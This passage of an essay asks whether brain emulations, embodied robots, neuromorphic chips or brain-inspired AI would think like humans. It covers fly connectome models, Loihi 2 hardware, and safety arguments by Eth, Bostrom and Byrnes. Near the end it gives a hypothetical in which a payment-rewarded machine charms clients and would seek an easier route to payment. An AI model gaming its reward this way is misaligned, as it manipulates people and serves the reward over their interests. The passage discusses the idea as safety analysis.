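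In his defence, Mandelbaum was imagining a body for a brain that had already been copied successfully, and Eon's fly has no such brain. It has no nerve cord, it can't learn, and hunger doesn't change how it responds to food. A good copy of a human brain might need a less carefully fitted body because it could learn to use the one it had, as people learn to use artificial limbs. That is why Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulated person with a generic spinal cord to need months of rehabilitation rather than a perfect cord. But today, when a simulated animal moves strangely, its builders may not know whether the problem is in the brain, the body or the link between them.

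### A worm's brain in a fly's body

They may not know which part of the system is responsible when it moves well, either. About two weeks after Eon announced its fly, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues (2026) posted a preprint about a "digital sphinx", which has the body of a fly and the brain of a worm. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the simulated fly's body sends sensory signals to a model of the connectome of *C. elegans*. Activity spreads through the worm's roughly 300 neurons to its motor neurons, which in a real worm control the muscles used for crawling. An artificial neural network then converts their activity into commands for the fly's leg muscles.

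Brunton's team trained this last network with deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase its reward. The sphinx learned to walk, and its movements looked realistic. Yet a worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain a program for coordinating six of them.

A simplified example shows how training could get a walk out of such unpromising material. Suppose the activity of two worm neurons happens to rise and fall at the rhythm of a fly's steps, one following sin ωt and the other cos ωt, a quarter of a cycle apart. The trained network can combine them to produce the same rhythm with any timing φ, because

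sin(ωt + φ) = cos φ × sin ωt + sin φ × cos ωt

Flies usually walk by moving three legs together and then the other three. The network can give the first three legs one value of φ and the others a value half a cycle later. In this example, the worm's neurons provide only a rhythm, and training supplies everything else needed to walk. The real sphinx has many more signals to combine, including feedback from the fly's own body. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that even a network of 300 neurons has enough randomness for training to produce reasonable leg movements.

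When a simulated animal contains a trained part, lifelike behaviour is not evidence that its brain is an accurate copy, or even that it comes from the right species. Cowley suggests asking whether a randomly connected network could do the same thing. Srinivas Turaga, a coauthor of the visual model that Eon used, thinks a random network might well produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon connected its brain. He also says Eon hasn't published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model is more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agrees, and says it might be better to call the fly a "digital twin" or an "embodied model" than a full copy.

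The sphinx may be a less direct criticism of Eon's fly than it appears. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts together, but Eon says that the controllers learned by imitation and that its team set the links by hand. If Eon's account is right, training explains why the fly walks well, but not why dust makes it groom and sugar makes it eat. There is better evidence that the wiring matters for those responses, since sugar almost never activated the feeding motor neuron in Shiu and colleagues' model after they shuffled the connection strengths. The parts of the fly's performance need separate tests, as in Minnick and colleagues' food-finding experiment.

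### When the right wiring helps

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, a study of walking, did include scrambled brains. Its controller, FlyGM, keeps the wiring of the fly's brain fixed and trains almost everything around it. An encoder compresses signals from the body, each neuron has its own adjustable settings, and a decoder turns the activity of the output neurons into movements. FlyGM first learned to imitate an ordinary artificial network that could already make the same body walk, then improved through reinforcement learning.

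The researchers gave the same training to three other networks. One was a connectome with shuffled partners, much like Minnick and colleagues' rewired networks. Another had completely random connections. The last was an ordinary layered network with more parameters than FlyGM. FlyGM learned to imitate its teacher faster than any of them. The table gives each controller's average error in the fly's heading, in degrees, at the end of training.

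| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 radians/s | Turning at 7 radians/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random, all connections equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

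The researchers compare the full version of FlyGM with the rewired network and conclude that the advantage of the fly's wiring grows as the task gets harder. But they gave the synapse counts and signs only to the full version, so a fairer comparison is between the two versions whose connections are all equal. The fly wiring still does better on every task, but its lead is 2.93 degrees in slow, straight walking and 2.55 degrees in the sharpest turn, so it doesn't grow. The extra advantage in sharp turns comes from the counts and signs, and we can't tell how much these would have helped a rewired network.

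This result is compatible with the sphinx. Training can make a fly's body walk with the wrong wiring, but the right wiring seems to make training easier, much as a right-handed person can learn to write with their left hand but will take longer. A consistent advantage over scrambled versions is better evidence than a lifelike walk because it shows that the wiring contributes something.

FlyGM doesn't show that the neurons are doing their original jobs. Its encoder reduces all sensory signals to 32 numbers and sends the same 32 to every sensory neuron, so a neuron from the eye gets the same input as one from a leg. The model also treats glutamate as excitatory, although it usually inhibits neurons in a fly's brain. The overall layout of the wiring probably helps even when individual neurons do something new. FlyGM is an interesting brain-inspired controller, but an emulation would need each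 neuron to play the part it played in the fly.

### Would a shared body lead to a shared mind?

The flies are also relevant to convergence, an idea with a long history in robotics. Rodney Brooks, who in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* describes embodied intelligence as his life's work, became known in the 1980s for building robots with no central model of the world. Layers of simple control linked their sensing directly to action. Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard later argued that an animal's body does some of the work we usually credit to its brain.

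A cricket's body, for example, helps it tell where a sound comes from. Sound waves in its breathing tubes strengthen or cancel one another depending on the sound's direction. Without this arrangement, according to Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain*, the cricket's neurons would have to work out the direction from tiny differences in when the sound reached each eardrum. If the eardrums were a centimetre apart, the difference would be at most about 30 millionths of a second. A machine with ears like a cricket's could also avoid this calculation, even if its brain were very different from a cricket's.

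George Lakoff and Mark Johnson applied the idea to abstract thought, which they believe relies on metaphors from bodily experience. Robohub's example is "she bit off more than she could chew", which on this theory would make no sense to anyone without certain bodily experiences. Similarly, according to Thompson and Cosmelli, the philosopher Alva Noë thinks that perceiving is partly the use of bodily skills, and that a creature therefore needs a body like ours to perceive as we do. Even if he is right, a machine with such a body might still lack something else that human perception requires.

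The simulated flies are evidence against the strong version of convergence. All the controllers in the FlyGM study had the same body, world and teacher, but they didn't develop the same organisation. After training, the sensory, central and motor neurons in FlyGM had distinct patterns of activity, while those in the random network behaved almost alike. The researchers attribute this difference to the wiring. The ordinary network has no such groups, but it could still walk. However, walking is only a small part of a fly's life, and fewer designs might work for a body that also had to feed, hide and find a mate.

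Sloman thinks that many supporters of embodied cognition overlook what thinking can do beyond controlling movement. His example in *Comments on “The Emulating Interview... with Rick Grush”* (2011) is a pair of meshed gear wheels. A toddler who plays with them may discover that they always turn in opposite directions. An older child can understand that they must, because the teeth are rigid and can't pass through one another, and some of them are always in contact. Although the two children have similar hands and the same toy, only the older one can reason about what is possible.

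Sloman thinks embodied theories may describe insects and microbes fairly well but don't explain this further ability. Their defenders could reply that the older child acquired it by handling objects for years. That may be true, but bodily experience would then be only part of the explanation.

People with different bodily experience can also come to think in similar ways. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), Sloman notes that children who are blind or deaf can develop similar abilities in different ways. Blind people talk and reason about rooms they have never seen. Having the same kind of brain, a shared language and a largely shared world seems to make up for considerable differences in the senses.

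Other animals provide evidence on both sides. Sloman lists crows and their relatives, primates, elephants and squirrels among the animals that can reason about possibilities. Crows have beaks instead of hands, and their forebrains lack the layered cortex of mammals, so the ability apparently doesn't require one type of body or one layout of neurons. Nobody knows whether crows and apes plan by the same internal process. But similar problems sometimes produce similar solutions. Flies and mammals have very different eyes, yet both send information about brightening and darkening along separate pathways and use it to detect the direction of motion. This supports the weak version of convergence, at least for a narrow problem with few good solutions.

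Language models are a harder test, because they have no bodies. In 1948 Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine with cameras, microphones and wheels, but decided it would take too long. He preferred to start with a brain that had almost no body, though he doubted it could learn languages, because this seemed to depend too much on the senses and on movement. In 2020, Aberystwyth University's *Why AI can't ever reach its full potential without a physical body* still made the general claim in its title, without qualification.

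Language models now write software, prove theorems and explain what "bite off more than you can chew" means, so a machine doesn't need a body of its own to reason or to use a bodily metaphor correctly. But the models learned from text by people who had bodies, so Lakoff and Johnson could still be right about where the metaphors came from. These successes also don't show that a machine without a body would think the way humans do.

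### Two minds in the same body

If engineers built a robot with human proportions, two hands and two forward-facing eyes, and ran it with an AI not copied from a brain, its behaviour would probably be its most human feature. It would walk around tables, open doors by their handles and put down one bag to pick up another, because our surroundings suit bodies of that shape.

Some of the human-shaped robot's representations might also resemble ours. Sloman describes a thirsty person who can't see whether a mug on the table contains water. They could estimate the probability, but it is simpler to stand up and look inside. Anything that sees the world from one place has to deal with hidden objects, and it would help to represent which movements would reveal them. A machine with cameras all over the room could do without such representations. But even the human-shaped robot might store the kitchen's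 layout as millions of exact coordinates, while a person remembers roughly where the mugs are.

The body would limit the robot's attention somewhat but its memory hardly at all. The robot couldn't look in two directions at once, but its hands and eyes wouldn't stop it from memorizing an entire phone book. Its learning could also be only partly like ours. In developmental robotics, according to Aberystwyth University, robots start from scratch like infants and first discover how simple objects behave. A robot that learned this way might come to expect unsupported cups to fall, but it could also copy a finished skill from another robot in seconds, which no infant can do.

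A robot's motives would depend mostly on its designers. A low battery could act somewhat like hunger, but only if the designers made the robot seek a charger. Having arms wouldn't make it want friends or care what others thought of it.

Now suppose the engineers put an emulation of the architect in the same robot. It would start with her memories, habits and motives, and would keep many of them even if the body fitted badly. People who have lost a limb can still feel pain in it, which suggests that a brain keeps some of the organisation it had before the loss. Without glands, real or simulated, the emulation might gradually lose her moods and drives, and years in a body that never got tired might change how it imagined a staircase. But much of the human body's influence on thought comes through evolution and childhood. A copy of an adult brain would already contain the results of both, while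 the other AI would lack them even though its body gave it the architect's reach and her view of the drawing board.

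## What brain-inspired chips determine and what they leave open

Companies are interested in brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips mainly because the brain uses so little energy. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new type of processor, possibly a neuromorphic one. His benchmark is the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts, because today's AI racks draw thousands of times more. But a chip could meet that target and still run an AI that thinks nothing like a person.

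### How a neuromorphic chip works

In a conventional computer, the processor and the main memory are separate, and moving data between them takes a lot of time and energy. A neuromorphic chip divides its memory among many small cores, so each core stores the numbers it works on. The cores communicate through messages called spikes, which an artificial neuron sends only when it fires.

Some of these chips can also learn by local rules, which change a connection using only information available at that connection. For example, a rule might raise a connection's strength from 40 to 41 when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and lower it from 40 to 39 when the sending neuron fires just after. Standard AI training instead sends information about errors back through the whole network.

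*Darwin3* (2023) sorts the leading brain-inspired chips into digital and partly analogue designs. A digital chip stores a neuron's voltage as a number, which a program updates. An analogue circuit uses a real voltage, which doesn't have to be calculated because a leaking capacitor loses charge much as a model neuron does.

### One spike on Loihi 2

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 is digital and has 120 cores, each with room for up to 8,192 neurons (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*). Each neuron is a short program that users can write themselves. Wang, Theilman and colleagues used these programs to run the fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues (2025, *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*).

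Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B, on another core, through 100 synapses. For every 0.1-millisecond step of the fly's time, A's core multiplies A's input by 0.98, so that the input fades, and moves A's voltage 0.5 per cent of the way towards that input. If the voltage rises more than 7 millivolts above rest, the core resets it and starts a counter that keeps A silent for 22 steps.

A's core then sends a message specifying a chip, a core and an index. B's core uses the index to find an entry in its own memory, which holds the connection's weight of 100, its delay of 18 steps and B's local address. The core adds 100 to the total that B will receive 18 steps later. At that step, B's program converts the total into millivolts, at 0.275 per synapse, and adds 27.5 to B's input. B's voltage then starts to rise.

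All the cores wait for one another before starting the next step, so a message that takes slightly longer to cross the chip doesn't change the result.

### The largest machines

Intel's Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, contains 1,152 of these chips. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, which runs on 960 Darwin 3 chips, has over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and typically uses about 2,000 watts, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). Darwin Monkey uses about a hundred times as much power as a human brain but has only 2 per cent as many neurons, and its neurons are far simpler.

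The number of neurons a machine can simulate also depends on how much memory and time each neuron needs, so published counts differ. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) describes a machine in Dresden with 35,000 chips and over five million processor cores. eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* gives 5 billion neurons for a machine of this size, assuming 1,000 per core, while HPCwire's *SpiNNcloud Systems Launches SpiNNaker2 to Advance Neuromorphic Computing for AI Systems* gives at least 10 billion for the Dresden machine.

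Realistic wiring reduces the capacity much further. The fly model has about 138,000 neurons and needed 12 Loihi 2 chips, which is about 11,500 neurons per chip. Hala Point's advertised capacity works out to about a million per chip. At the fly model's density, Hala Point would hold 96 copies of the model, or about 13 million neurons, less than a fifth as many as a mouse brain has. Better software might fit more neurons on each chip, since Wang and colleagues used only 56 per cent of the average core's memory. Intel says Hala Point isn't intended for modelling brains.

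### Two programs on the same chip

If brain-inspired chips imposed human-like thinking, very different programs should become more human-like when they run on them. Loihi 2 allows a rough test, because in 2025 researchers ran both a simulation of a fly's brain and a language model on it.

Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 of the fly's sugar-sensing neurons on the chip and compared the spike rates across the network with those from a conventional simulator. Most rates were close, and the differences came from two approximations in the chip's program. It limited connection weights to between −256 and 255, although the fly's range from −2,405 to 1,897, and it delivered the sugar signal to a neuron's input instead of directly to its voltage. When the researchers made both changes in a simulator on an ordinary computer, it produced the same average spike rates as the chip.

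Abreu and colleagues took an existing language model, which two of them had helped develop, and put its 24 main blocks on 24 chips. They left out the layers that convert tokens (words or pieces of words) to and from the model's internal numbers.

| | Fly brain model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12 | 24 |
| Size | 138,000 neurons, 15 million weighted connections | 370 million parameters in the full model |
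| Origin of the connections | Microscope images of a fly's brain | Training on text |
| Messages between neurons | Identical spikes | Numbers |
| Learning on the chip | None | None |
| Speed | One second of fly activity in 54 milliseconds | 41.5 tokens a second |

The two programs even share some arithmetic. The language model keeps a running memory h, which it updates for each token by the rule

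h_new = f × h_old + (1 − f) × c

Here c is new information from the current token, and f is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the text. If f stayed at 0.98, half of the old content would remain after 34 tokens, perhaps a sentence or two. The fly model also multiplies each neuron's input by 0.98 at every step, so half of it remains after 34 steps, but those steps cover only 3.4 milliseconds of simulated time. Both programs use the same operation, one to follow a text and the other to simulate a fly's response to sugar.

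Programs can run on the chip without using all of its most brain-like features. The language model's neurons send numbers, while the fly's send simple spikes, and neither program learns on the chip. The language model used 0.405 joules per token and about 17 watts in total, slightly less than a human brain uses, but it was still a weak language model. Abreu and colleagues adapted a version of it to the chip's precision and tested it on a conventional processor, where it averaged 39.8 per cent on six language tests, compared with 41.1 per cent for a transformer of the same size.

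Darwin Monkey is a second example. insideHPC reports that it can run a version of the DeepSeek language model and can "preliminarily" simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques. The macaque simulation can match a real brain only in size, because nobody has mapped a macaque's wiring. The machine has about 50 synapses per neuron, fewer than half the connections per neuron in the fly model.

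### Why the chip doesn't determine the algorithm

A programmable chip determines how much energy each operation uses and how fast it runs, and its memory limits how large a program can be. Within those limits, the programmer chooses the operations and their order, so the chip leaves the algorithm open. This fits Marr's view that the levels of analysis are loosely coupled.

The same algorithm can also move between chips. Wang and colleagues ran the fly model on ordinary processors and on Loihi 2, and *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. An emulation of the architect could keep its cognitive structure when moved from a conventional computer to a neuromorphic one, if the new machine had enough memory and precision.

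SpiNNaker2, the chip in the Dresden machine, contains 152 processors based on the ARM design, which is also common in phones, and they run neural networks as ordinary software, according to *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024). Its maker has installed a system with 656,640 cores at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports that the company promotes the system for solving equations, optimisation and machine learning. Running on this hardware doesn't give an equation-solving program human traits such as moods or a wish for company.

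Flies, crows and people all think with neurons, yet their minds are very different. So a chip that imitated neurons perfectly would still need something like a human brain's organisation before it could think like a human.

### How hardware can steer designers

Hardware can still influence which algorithms people choose. Much of a transformer's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers and comparing each new token with every earlier one. Abreu and colleagues chose a model that does neither, because it suits Loihi 2. Within each table, the weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a shared constant, so the model adds, subtracts or skips each input. With inputs of 3, 5 and 2 and weights of 1, 0 and −1, for example, it calculates 3 − 2 = 1. It also uses a running memory instead of comparing each new token with earlier ones.

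This choice affects one of the five features, the limits of memory. A transformer keeps a separate record of every token it can look back at, whereas this model must compress everything it has read into 24,576 numbers, 1,024 in each of its 24 blocks. People also tend to remember the gist of a long conversation better than its exact words, so using less demanding operations may have led the designers to a slightly more human type of memory. The resemblance is loose, though, and nothing suggests that the model forgets the same things as a person.

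This algorithm suited Loihi 2, but neither requires the other. The same model runs on Nvidia's H100, a conventional AI processor, where it generated about 13 tokens a second and used about 10 joules for each. On a long text of 16,000 tokens, the H100 read 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy per token. Designers choosing between these two chips therefore have reasons to prefer different algorithms for different jobs.

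Limited memory on a chip can also discourage engineers from including learning. Some neurons in the fly have over 10,000 inputs, too many for a Loihi 2 core to store separately. Wang and colleagues stored all of a neuron's inputs with the same weight as one shared entry, which reduced the largest number of entries from 10,356 to 165. This works only because the weights never change. If the emulated fly learned, connections that share a weight might later need different ones. A method that kept the sources separate needed 20 chips instead of 12, and the researchers had to cut the largest sets of inputs to 4,096. An engineer trying to save money could therefore build a copied brain that can't form new memories.

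Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about using the brain as a guide, and want changing synapses, sparse spikes and links between the senses to shape the design of future AI and its hardware. They also argue that several features of today's language models, such as attention, resemble processes in the brain. If they are right, the resemblance arose on conventional chips, so it didn't depend on brain-like hardware. Hardware that runs sparse activity efficiently might lead to further similarities, but many algorithms with sparse activity have nothing else in common with human thought.

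### Skills that belong to one device

Analogue hardware weakens the separation between program and machine. No two analogue components are exactly alike, so a network that learns on one device may come to depend on that device's quirks. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this "mortal computation", because what the network has learned is lost when the hardware fails.

Suppose a skill requires a component to double its input. On the first device, the component delivers 80 per cent of the strength the network sets, so the network learns a setting of 2.5, which gives the required 2. If engineers copy that setting to a second device whose component delivers 110 per cent, that component will multiply its input by 2.75 instead of 2. A large network may have millions of such errors, so copying its settings could ruin the skill.

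Engineers could measure every component and correct for its quirks, though this might be slow and expensive. Alternatively, they could train the second device to give the same answers as the first, but they would then be aiming only at weak equivalence. The makers of an emulation on analogue chips would face the same problem, since they would have to adjust each device until its parts behaved like those of the scanned brain.

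Engineers can also make use of a component's flaws. Researchers led by Peking University built a chip from phase-change memristors, memory devices whose electrical conductance drifts over time. Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026) explains that the drift, once considered a defect, is predictable enough within a certain period to do part of the calculation. The chip completes a step in 2.12 milliseconds, and Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) compares the chip's speed with the brain's in its title. But the chip's main demonstration was a geometry task, reconstructing the folded surface of the brain.

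With mortal computation, a machine could not copy its skills as files, an important trait it would share with people, who have to teach theirs. Mortal computation would not determine which skills the machine had. One analogue device could learn to recognise faces and another to control a pump, and each would lose what it had learned when it broke.

### When timing matters

Hardware could also affect thought through timing, but a digital machine can keep the timing in a simulated brain right however fast it runs. In the fly model, whether a neuron fires depends partly on how close together its inputs arrive in simulated time. In the sugar experiment, one second of fly activity took 4.4 seconds on the conventional simulator and 54 milliseconds on Loihi 2, with similar spike rates.

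Actual speed matters once a program has to control a body in the real world. The conventional simulator would be too slow to steer a robot fly, while Loihi 2 would be more than fast enough. But Loihi 2's advantage depends on most neurons staying silent. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire about 40 times a second, a simulated second took 5.8 seconds on Loihi 2 and 14 on the conventional simulator, so both ran slower than real time.

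Analogue machines have less freedom, because their circuits don't pause for late messages. BrainScaleS-2, a European system with analogue neurons, runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. EBRAINS reports that a rack with around 12,000 neurons takes about a microsecond to pass a spike from one chip to another. At that speed, a microsecond corresponds to a millisecond in a living brain, which is more than half of the fly model's delay between neurons. Moving a neuron to a different chip could therefore change when its signals arrive, and so what the network computes. Engineers would have to allow for this in an emulation, but accurate timing alone wouldn't make a network think like a human, because an emulated fly brain could have it too.

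### Physical layout and consciousness

According to integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on integrated information, a measure of how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, and not on the program the system runs. A conventional processor uses the same few circuits to simulate one neuron after another, so its physical layout is very different from a brain's. An analogue chip with a separate circuit for every neuron could have much more integrated information while running the same model.

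Loihi 2 might not qualify, even though it is neuromorphic. In the fly model, each core handles about 96 neurons on average, and their messages share the same network, so the chip's physical connections don't match the fly's wiring.

If the theory is right, an emulation of the architect on an analogue machine might be conscious while the same emulation on a conventional computer is not. This contradicts the conclusion Chalmers drew from his silicon neurons. But the claim is about experience, so both emulations could still remember the same childhood, make the same mistakes in arithmetic and want to win the same competition.

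## AI built on the brain's design without copying a brain

A brain-like chip's design doesn't determine which algorithm it runs, so engineers who want a machine that thinks the way humans do might borrow the brain's learning rules or layout instead. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as smart as people in most or all respects. Programmers could invent the algorithms from scratch, base them loosely on the brain, or emulate one particular brain. Eth calls the second kind "neuromorphic", though it could run on ordinary chips.

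Engineers who build AI loosely based on the brain need to understand what the brain's parts do. They have to know what the hippocampus does for memory, for example, well enough to write a program that does the same job. The makers of an emulation need details, such as the strength of each synapse, but may not need to know what each detail is for. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between the two approaches.

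### Stopping halfway

Eth expects AI safety to follow a J-shaped curve as designers borrow more from the brain, falling at first and then rising. Borrowed parts make a system messier, so it is harder to give it the values its makers have chosen. A very close copy makes up for this because it already contains human values, including compassion. A loose copy is the least safe because it is messy and lacks that compassion.

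The worry behind the low point of the curve comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation the same year. Bostrom thinks programmers might pick up a few of the brain's principles and build a working AI without fully understanding it. He compares this to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. People who worked out a design mathematically from first principles would be more likely to understand what they had built.

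Bostrom also doubts that researchers aiming for emulation could avoid producing something less faithful first. He expects crude emulations, each with a "distorted human-ish mind", to come before good ones, and he thinks the research would probably lead to loosely brain-based AI even earlier. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, adds that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to be economically useful. An emulation of the architect might design saleable buildings long before it cared about the safety of the people in them, so a company could make money without finishing the copy.

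Part of this comparison is out of date, because today's language models borrow very little from the brain, yet their makers can't predict many of their abilities from the design. These models resemble another of Bostrom's routes, in which massive computing power partly replaces insight. Poor understanding is therefore not unique to brain-based AI. The claim that an AI would lack human motives is more specific to brain-based AI, and whether it is true depends on where in the brain those motives come from.

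### A learner and its drives

In *Two Subsystems* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem.

The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts life with its learning rules and rough layout in place. But its adjustable values, which most researchers take to be synapse strengths, start random, so its first outputs are useless. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains instincts that the genome specifies, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and it calculates a person's innate drives.

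The drives train the learner through reward. When a hungry animal eats, the Steering Subsystem sends a signal that strengthens whatever led to the food. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high status, so two similar learning systems end up behaving very differently. AI engineers can likewise train one algorithm to play chess or Go by changing the reward and the input.

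The simulated flies described earlier show the same division. Minnick and colleagues wrote the punishment signal that taught their fly to avoid an odour. If they had paired the signal with any other odour the fly could distinguish, the same rule would have taught it to avoid that one, even if it came from good food. Byrnes suspects that the fly's mushroom body and the human cortex descend from the same ancient learning system.

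The Steering Subsystem needs its own senses because the genome can't attach an instinct to a concept the cortex hasn't learned yet, when it's impossible to predict which neurons will represent that concept. For example, a mouse's brainstem has a crude detector for dark shapes that expand overhead, wired directly to a circuit for running away. People seem to have an innate face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

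Human desires are about much more than the blobs a crude detector responds to. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has suggested how crude detectors and learned concepts might become linked, using sexual attraction as his example. The same idea could apply to faces. When a baby sees its mother, the blob detector fires while neurons in the baby's cortex are learning to recognise her, so the brain can connect the two. Later, the learned concept could trigger the drive even when she turned sideways and the blobs disappeared. Byrnes thinks Cannell's idea is very much on the right track.

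Other researchers have reached similar views. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in Asterisk, praises Byrnes's synthesis, and its author proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions (scores that a learning system tries to reduce) to train different parts of the cortex. But Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Others think evolution "pretrains" the cortex, so it can do useful things from the start.

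### The same learning with different motives

If Byrnes is right, engineers could copy the brain's learning system and replace its drives. He thinks a capable AI might need an innate curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language. It wouldn't need the drives behind love, guilt or a sense of fairness. Byrnes's evidence is that some sociopaths understand the world very well and carry out elaborate plans, though their social instincts differ greatly from most people's.

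A common learning rule shows how such a machine could learn just as a person does and want something else. Let V be how much a system values an event, and r the reward it receives when the event happens. After each event, the system updates V by

V_new = V + 0.1 × (r − V)

Suppose two machines use this rule and work in the architect's office. The first has a human-like social drive, so a client's smile gives it a reward of 1. After ten smiles, the value it assigns to a smile has risen from 0 to 0.65. The second machine gets a reward of 1 only when a client pays an invoice. Ten smiles leave the value of a smile at 0, but ten payments raise the value of a payment to 0.65. If the rewards then stop, ten more smiles lower the first machine's value for a smile to 0.23, and ten more payments lower the second machine's value for a payment by the same amount. The two machines therefore have identical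 learning and unlearning curves.

The second machine might even become charming. If a client who smiles goes on to pay half the time, and the machine credits the smile with the payment, the value of a smile will settle at around 0.5. The machine would work to please clients until it found an easier way to get paid. (The brain's own rule is surely more complicated, and Byrnes thinks nobody has discovered it yet.)

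Jeff Hawkins, who also wants to reverse-engineer the cortex, argues that a cortex on its own is safe because it has no goals. Byrnes agrees that it has no goals. MuZero, a game-playing program, would likewise produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. But nobody plans to sell an AI like that, and developers who add drives will probably choose ones that suit the product, such as increasing a bank balance. Byrnes expects developers to leave out human social drives because nobody knows how the brain implements them and a capable AI doesn't need them.

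This last step is a forecast about developers, who could decide otherwise. But the argument supports Eth's curve, because under Byrnes's theory engineers could reproduce almost all of the brain's volume and still miss the small part that human motives ultimately come from.

### How much could upbringing supply?

Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, is more optimistic that brain-like AI would resemble us. He thinks evolution supplies a learning algorithm, a rough layout, a reward system and a few simple circuits, and that people learn nearly everything else from experience, including how to reason. He therefore expects a similar learner raised in the real world, in something like a human body, to develop something like a human mind.

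His best evidence comes from animals and people whose brains received unusual inputs. In a 2000 experiment, Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed the kinds of feature detectors found in visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not quite as well as normal. Some blind people have learned to navigate by echoes, which they process largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex.

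Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to hold a detailed mind. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can store 6 billion bits. By his count, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so even one bit per synapse would take more than 16,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. The genome therefore can't list every connection, but it could still encode innate mental programs, because a short rule such as "connect each cell of type A to the nearest cell of type B" can wire up millions of neurons.

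The opposing view, which Cannell calls evolved modularity, is that the mind consists of many specialised programs, each evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. One commenter on his essay pointed out that different people use the same brain regions for the same tasks, and damage to certain regions can leave someone unable to recognise faces. Many mammals can do complicated things soon after birth. People also learn from far fewer examples than artificial networks do, which suggests they start with more built in.

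Cannell replied that damage to a region would destroy whatever it had learned, so face blindness doesn't favour either theory. That seems right. He also called the rewiring experiments decisive against innate modules in the cortex, which goes too far. Rerouting a ferret's optic nerve provides strong evidence about the senses, but working out what another person intends may depend on innate structure that these experiments didn't test.

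In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) proposes a compromise in which Cannell's theory is a good starting point for the cortex and the other learning regions, and evolved modularity is a good one for the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes and Cannell agree that a full description of a person's innate drives might take thousands of lines of simplified computer code.

They disagree about what those lines would contain. Cannell thinks infants learn mainly from curiosity and from a drive for "empowerment", which means having many options in future. He thinks the wish for status isn't innate, and that children learn to influence what their parents think of them because it affects almost everything they can do. Byrnes thinks the drive for status is innate, because infants can't realistically calculate what will give them more options. Researchers have found small groups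 of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability. This supports Byrnes on social drives in general, but it doesn't settle whether people have an innate drive for status.

| | Evolved modularity | Byrnes | Cannell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cortex contains at birth | Many specialised programs | Learning rules and a rough layout | Learning rules and a rough layout |
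| Source of social motives | Evolved programs | Specific innate drives, shaped by learning | Mostly curiosity and empowerment, shaped by learning |
| What a machine with only the learner and a human upbringing would lack | Many human ways of thinking, and human motives | Human motives | Little, if it had those two general drives |

Even if Cannell's theory is right, a company would have to give a brain-like AI a human kind of upbringing for it to think like a human. One trained on stock prices might learn the way we do but have hardly any of our concepts.

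### An early attempt with 2.5 million neurons

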